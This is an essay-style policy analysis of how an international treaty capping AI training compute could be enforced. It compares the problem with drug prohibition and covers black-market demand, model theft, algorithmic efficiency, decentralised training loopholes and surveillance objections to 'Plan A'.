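About 25 million people use cocaine, so a dealer who loses one customer can easily find another. Sellers of illegal compute would have far fewer customers, because a large training run takes engineers and a building as well as chips. That limits the market to companies, governments and a few rich groups. Police could watch these buyers more closely than they can watch drug users, but each buyer would have much more money and more ways to resist.

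### Customers with something to lose

Most AI companies own assets that a court can seize. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and its owner could hardly move it to avoid seizure. Small clusters are valuable too. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes an earlier version of the draft treaty that set the threshold at eight H100-equivalents, worth $200,000 to $300,000. Few individuals own that much hardware. Scher hopes that most owners will be companies that either obey the law or employ someone willing to report them, but is unsure whether this would be enough to find the smaller data centres.

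Whistleblowers are a bigger threat to large projects than to small ones. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier of AI, so others might notice if a government recruited the best of them into a secret programme. But about 79 chips could break the draft's limit within a year, and they would need only a handful of staff, whom the owner could choose for their loyalty. People in a secret government project would also risk much more by reporting it than employees of a private firm.

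The owner of an illegal model can't sell it openly, so any profit has to come from private use, such as trading shares or breaking into computers. At first, there would be little to gain from breaking the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times that much computing to train. Somebody who broke the limit with current methods would probably get a worse model than the best free ones. The temptation would grow if new methods let a small run produce a model that nobody could get lawfully.

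Fines would have to be very large to deter the largest companies. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is about $110 million a day, so a $100 million fine would be less than one day's spending. Scher contrasts the $10 billion market for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a company's shares are worth far more than its yearly sales. Still, Anthropic alone now spends about as much in a quarter as that whole market was worth.

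Companies this rich can also try to change the law. Barnett expects them to lobby against restrictions, as they already do against milder regulation, and cites one company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. The drug industry's lobbying helped weaken the DEA's powers in 2016, and AI companies could do the same to an agency that enforced a treaty. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments that expected a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and their own police would then not want to find them.

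### How demand responds to price

Nobody has measured the elasticity of demand for illegal compute, because no country has banned compute in the way a treaty would. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, but those sales are poor evidence of demand under a treaty. The buyers' own government lets them use the chips, and many might have bought lawfully if they could.

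The published figures concern lawful demand, and even those figures are weak. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) models future electricity use by assuming elasticities between −0.2 and −0.7, based on studies of internet services. If these were right, doubling the price would cut purchases by 13 to 38 percent and raise total spending by 23 to 74 percent.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tried to estimate how a model's price affects the number of tokens (fragments of words) that software developers use per request. The estimates ranged from −0.12 to +0.19 depending on the statistical method, so the paper could not establish whether a higher price reduces use. As prices fell, coding agents went from using 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. But the models also improved over those months, and people give harder work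 to better models.

A ban could greatly shrink the black market for AI compute and still leave the most dangerous buyers in it. For a treaty, the demand that remains after ordinary customers leave therefore matters more than average demand. A company that can rent lawful chips may refuse to pay even a small premium for smuggled ones, but a government that wants a forbidden model would hardly notice the premium. Even doubling the price of 79 H100s adds about $2.5 million.

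Lawful buyers now compete with smugglers for the same chips. CNAS (2026) argues that the shortage of chips in the United States makes it more urgent to stop smuggling. A ban on large training runs might ease that shortage, which would also make chips cheaper for smugglers.

### Other ways to get the same thing

If existing models were legally available, most ordinary businesses would not turn to smugglers. Barnett also suggests that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent computing time in large data centres instead.

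Renting could also defeat the treaty if some countries stayed outside it. A developer whose own country had banned large training runs could rent chips in a non-member country, much as Chinese developers have rented chips in Malaysia and Thailand. This would reduce smuggling, but the forbidden training would still happen.

The cheapest substitute for illegal compute is to copy a model that somebody else has trained. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the parameters of the top open models take up around one terabyte. That fits on a portable hard drive. Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold such a model, and the draft treaty lets anyone keep 16 without monitoring.

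Unlike a stolen kilogram of heroin, which can be consumed only once, one stolen model could supply everyone who has suitable chips. A government also could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and in saved checkpoints. Theft would reduce the demand for forbidden training, since a thief gets the model without paying to train it, but it would create new demand for small groups of unmonitored chips. Barnett therefore thinks preventing anyone from training a dangerous model would cost far less than stopping people from running it afterwards.

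### Less computing for the same ability

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, but estimates of the pace differ enormously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median factor of about 10, but individual estimates ran from 2 to 400, and the paper describes its method as quite unreliable. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60. The figure of 60 is also the headline of a forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which drew the objection that this figure was too high.

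The choice of rate matters a lot for a treaty. About 40,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. The table shows how long after Grok 4's release in July 2025 a developer could match it with less compute, if each rate stayed constant and the run lasted a year.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | 10^24 FLOP is enough | 16 H100s are enough | One H100 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
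| 2-fold | 9.0 years | 11.3 years | 15.3 years |
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 7.1 years | 9.6 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 3.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |

These are not forecasts, since no rate is likely to hold for that long. Algorithmic progress may also help small illegal runs less than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers, the design nearly all large models now use, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both save a larger share of the compute in large runs than in small ones. If later improvements are similar, a developer with a few hundred hidden chips would gain much less from them than a company with a hundred thousand.

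A treaty could also try to slow the trend by restricting research. Barnett thinks some restrictions of this kind would be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months. Scher wants to ban AI research outright but admits checking other countries' compliance looks "pretty hard". If progress continued until a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, Barnett expects limits on compute would stop working altogether.

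Drug enforcement gives smugglers a reason to carry stronger drugs, and a compute limit would give outlaws a reason to get by with fewer chips. The two cases have little else in common. Traffickers have to manufacture every dose of fentanyl, whereas anyone can copy a training method for free once it is published. Lawful companies also develop most of the new methods that reduce the need for compute, because computing is expensive for them too. A treaty that restrained those companies could therefore slow the fall in the amount of compute needed, even though it would give outlaws more reason to economise.

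### The price of running a model

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of running a model that reaches a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model could do so for 0.04 cents. Prices fall about 75-fold a year when an ability is new, but less than 5-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates, which range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

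The 13-fold figure is not a sound basis for predicting how many chips an illegal training run would need. Part of the fall probably comes from competition, since a company can charge extra until rivals catch up. Developers can also cut running costs by training a small model for longer, which increases the computing needed for training.

As AI models become cheaper to run, lawful AI services become more attractive, but people can also run a stolen or published model on less hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. Police could never search every gaming computer for such a model. But somebody has to train it first, usually in a large data centre, where a treaty would have a much better chance of stopping the training.

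Training a model has also become harder to distinguish from running it. Developers now improve many models by having them attempt thousands of problems and learn from the best attempts. In one such project, INTELLECT-2, running the model to produce the attempts took four times as much computing as updating it. A model that could do AI research might discover better training methods without any new training run, which is one reason Barnett would prohibit such models.

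### Training over the internet

A developer can also spread a training run over many sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine what they have learned. If they did this after every step over ordinary home internet connections, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A method called DiLoCo lets each site take up to 500 steps before it communicates, which cuts the traffic by up to 500-fold. But the model learns less from each operation, so eight sites need 1.5 times as much computing as one to train an equally good model. A rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much.

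Runs of this kind were growing 20-fold a year at the end of 2025, while frontier runs were growing 5-fold. But they started at about a thousandth of the scale of frontier runs, so they would need more than five years to catch up even if both trends held. Epoch thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade, mainly because their organisers can't gather enough chips.

That is reassuring for a treaty with a high limit. It is much less reassuring for the draft by Scher and colleagues, because the largest of these runs used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than half the draft's limit. The biggest active network at the time could have reached 10^24 FLOP in about 13 days.

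The methods have improved since. In April, Google DeepMind (2026) described a version of DiLoCo that works at internet-scale bandwidth and can combine different generations of chips, which would suit a buyer who had to take whatever smugglers could supply. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, from a cryptocurrency news site, calls Orion-100B the largest decentralised run ever announced. The run trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 older A100 chips in five American data centres, at about 65 percent of the speed of ordinary training. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, the company's own account, says each machine held only part of the model. But training a model with many parameters doesn't necessarily use much computing. Those 48 chips equal about 15 H100s and would need more than five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

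Even so, the technique exposes a gap in the draft's 16-chip rule. Eight clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $4 million. They could be linked over the internet to match an ordinary run of 10^24 FLOP in just under a year, even after the loss from splitting the work. No single site would exceed the allowance. Barnett suggests several responses, including a smaller allowance, a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each would subject more lawful users to some form of inspection.

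### Medicine factories or cocaine

In July 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered critics who had called Plan A's chip rules Orwellian. He distinguished a rule's direct burden from the harm done by enforcing it. The ban on cocaine led to no-knock police raids, street searches, and violent cartels. Controls on the makers and sellers of Xanax have caused paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14 and most people never notice the rules. Alexander expects the chip rules to resemble the Xanax controls because they would mostly apply to a few factories and large data centres.

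Alexander guesses that they would make the chip industry more heavily regulated than about 95 percent of American industries, up from around the middle, and raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. Alexander also notes that the Trump administration had already ordered chipmakers in January 2026 to check their customers, with little public protest.

Phones and laptops would stay outside the rules at first. Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which even the Chinese government couldn't do secretly. Under the plan, governments would step in if production of consumer devices were on course to reach about twice its present level, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s. They might issue tradable production quotas or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI.

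Gaming graphics cards are a more practical source of computing power than phones. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, considers a buyer who stockpiles them. It estimates that data-centre chips were about three times as fast as gaming cards at training large models in 2025 and would be about five times as fast by 2035. A buyer with a large stockpile could still quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but could not keep up with the most advanced models.

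Plan A's margin for consumer devices also depends on training methods. If the number of devices in the world doubled, someone would need to link half as large a share of them. If the computing needed for a given ability fell 3-fold a year, better methods would halve that share in less than eight months. Plan A would make this harder to prevent in one respect, because it requires companies to publish the research behind their models. Alexander presents publication as a way to stop any company or country from getting too far ahead, but people running a hidden project could read the same papers.

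### The case against the controls

Critics fear that inspections would spread from data centres to ordinary computers. Barnett supports the controls but gives critics some grounds for this fear, because several of the proposed responses to better training methods involve monitoring smaller clusters. Controls on methamphetamine ingredients spread in the same way, from bulk suppliers to people buying cold medicine.

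*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A posted in July 2026, raises a different objection, about the large data centres themselves. Governments would have physical access to the text that passes through nearly every AI system, so if people came to use AI for business, engineering and politics, officials could watch almost everything they did. Plan A promises that some consumer services will store no data, but it caps the computing with a full guarantee at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and allows a million times as much, up to 100 billion, without one. People couldn't avoid the monitoring by running new advanced models at home, because the plan bans companies from training new models that anyone may download.

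The critique adds that a government could drop the privacy promise and keep the rest of the plan. A Plan A author replied that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on downloadable models and with much more private computing, and that the alternatives would lead to worse surveillance. Another commenter doubted that governments would choose the more private version, because any plan to control AI has a nearly identical version that gives more power to whoever carries it out. Alexander also concedes that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban on downloadable models and skip the measures meant to spread power.

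Whether the controls would resemble those on medicine factories or the ban on cocaine depends mainly on how much hardware a violation needs. If it takes 100,000 chips, officials can concentrate on chipmakers and a limited number of very large buildings, and Alexander's comparison is good. If a few dozen chips are enough, police have to trace small sales and search ordinary premises. If a gaming computer is enough, they would have to intrude on millions of people or give up enforcing the limit. The objection about surveillance inside large data centres holds in all these cases but is more serious if running a model can itself be a violation, because inspectors would then have to examine what people ask it to do.

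The amount of hardware needed is likely to fall, but nobody can say how quickly. Barnett warns that governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it, so he urges them to start tracking chips now.
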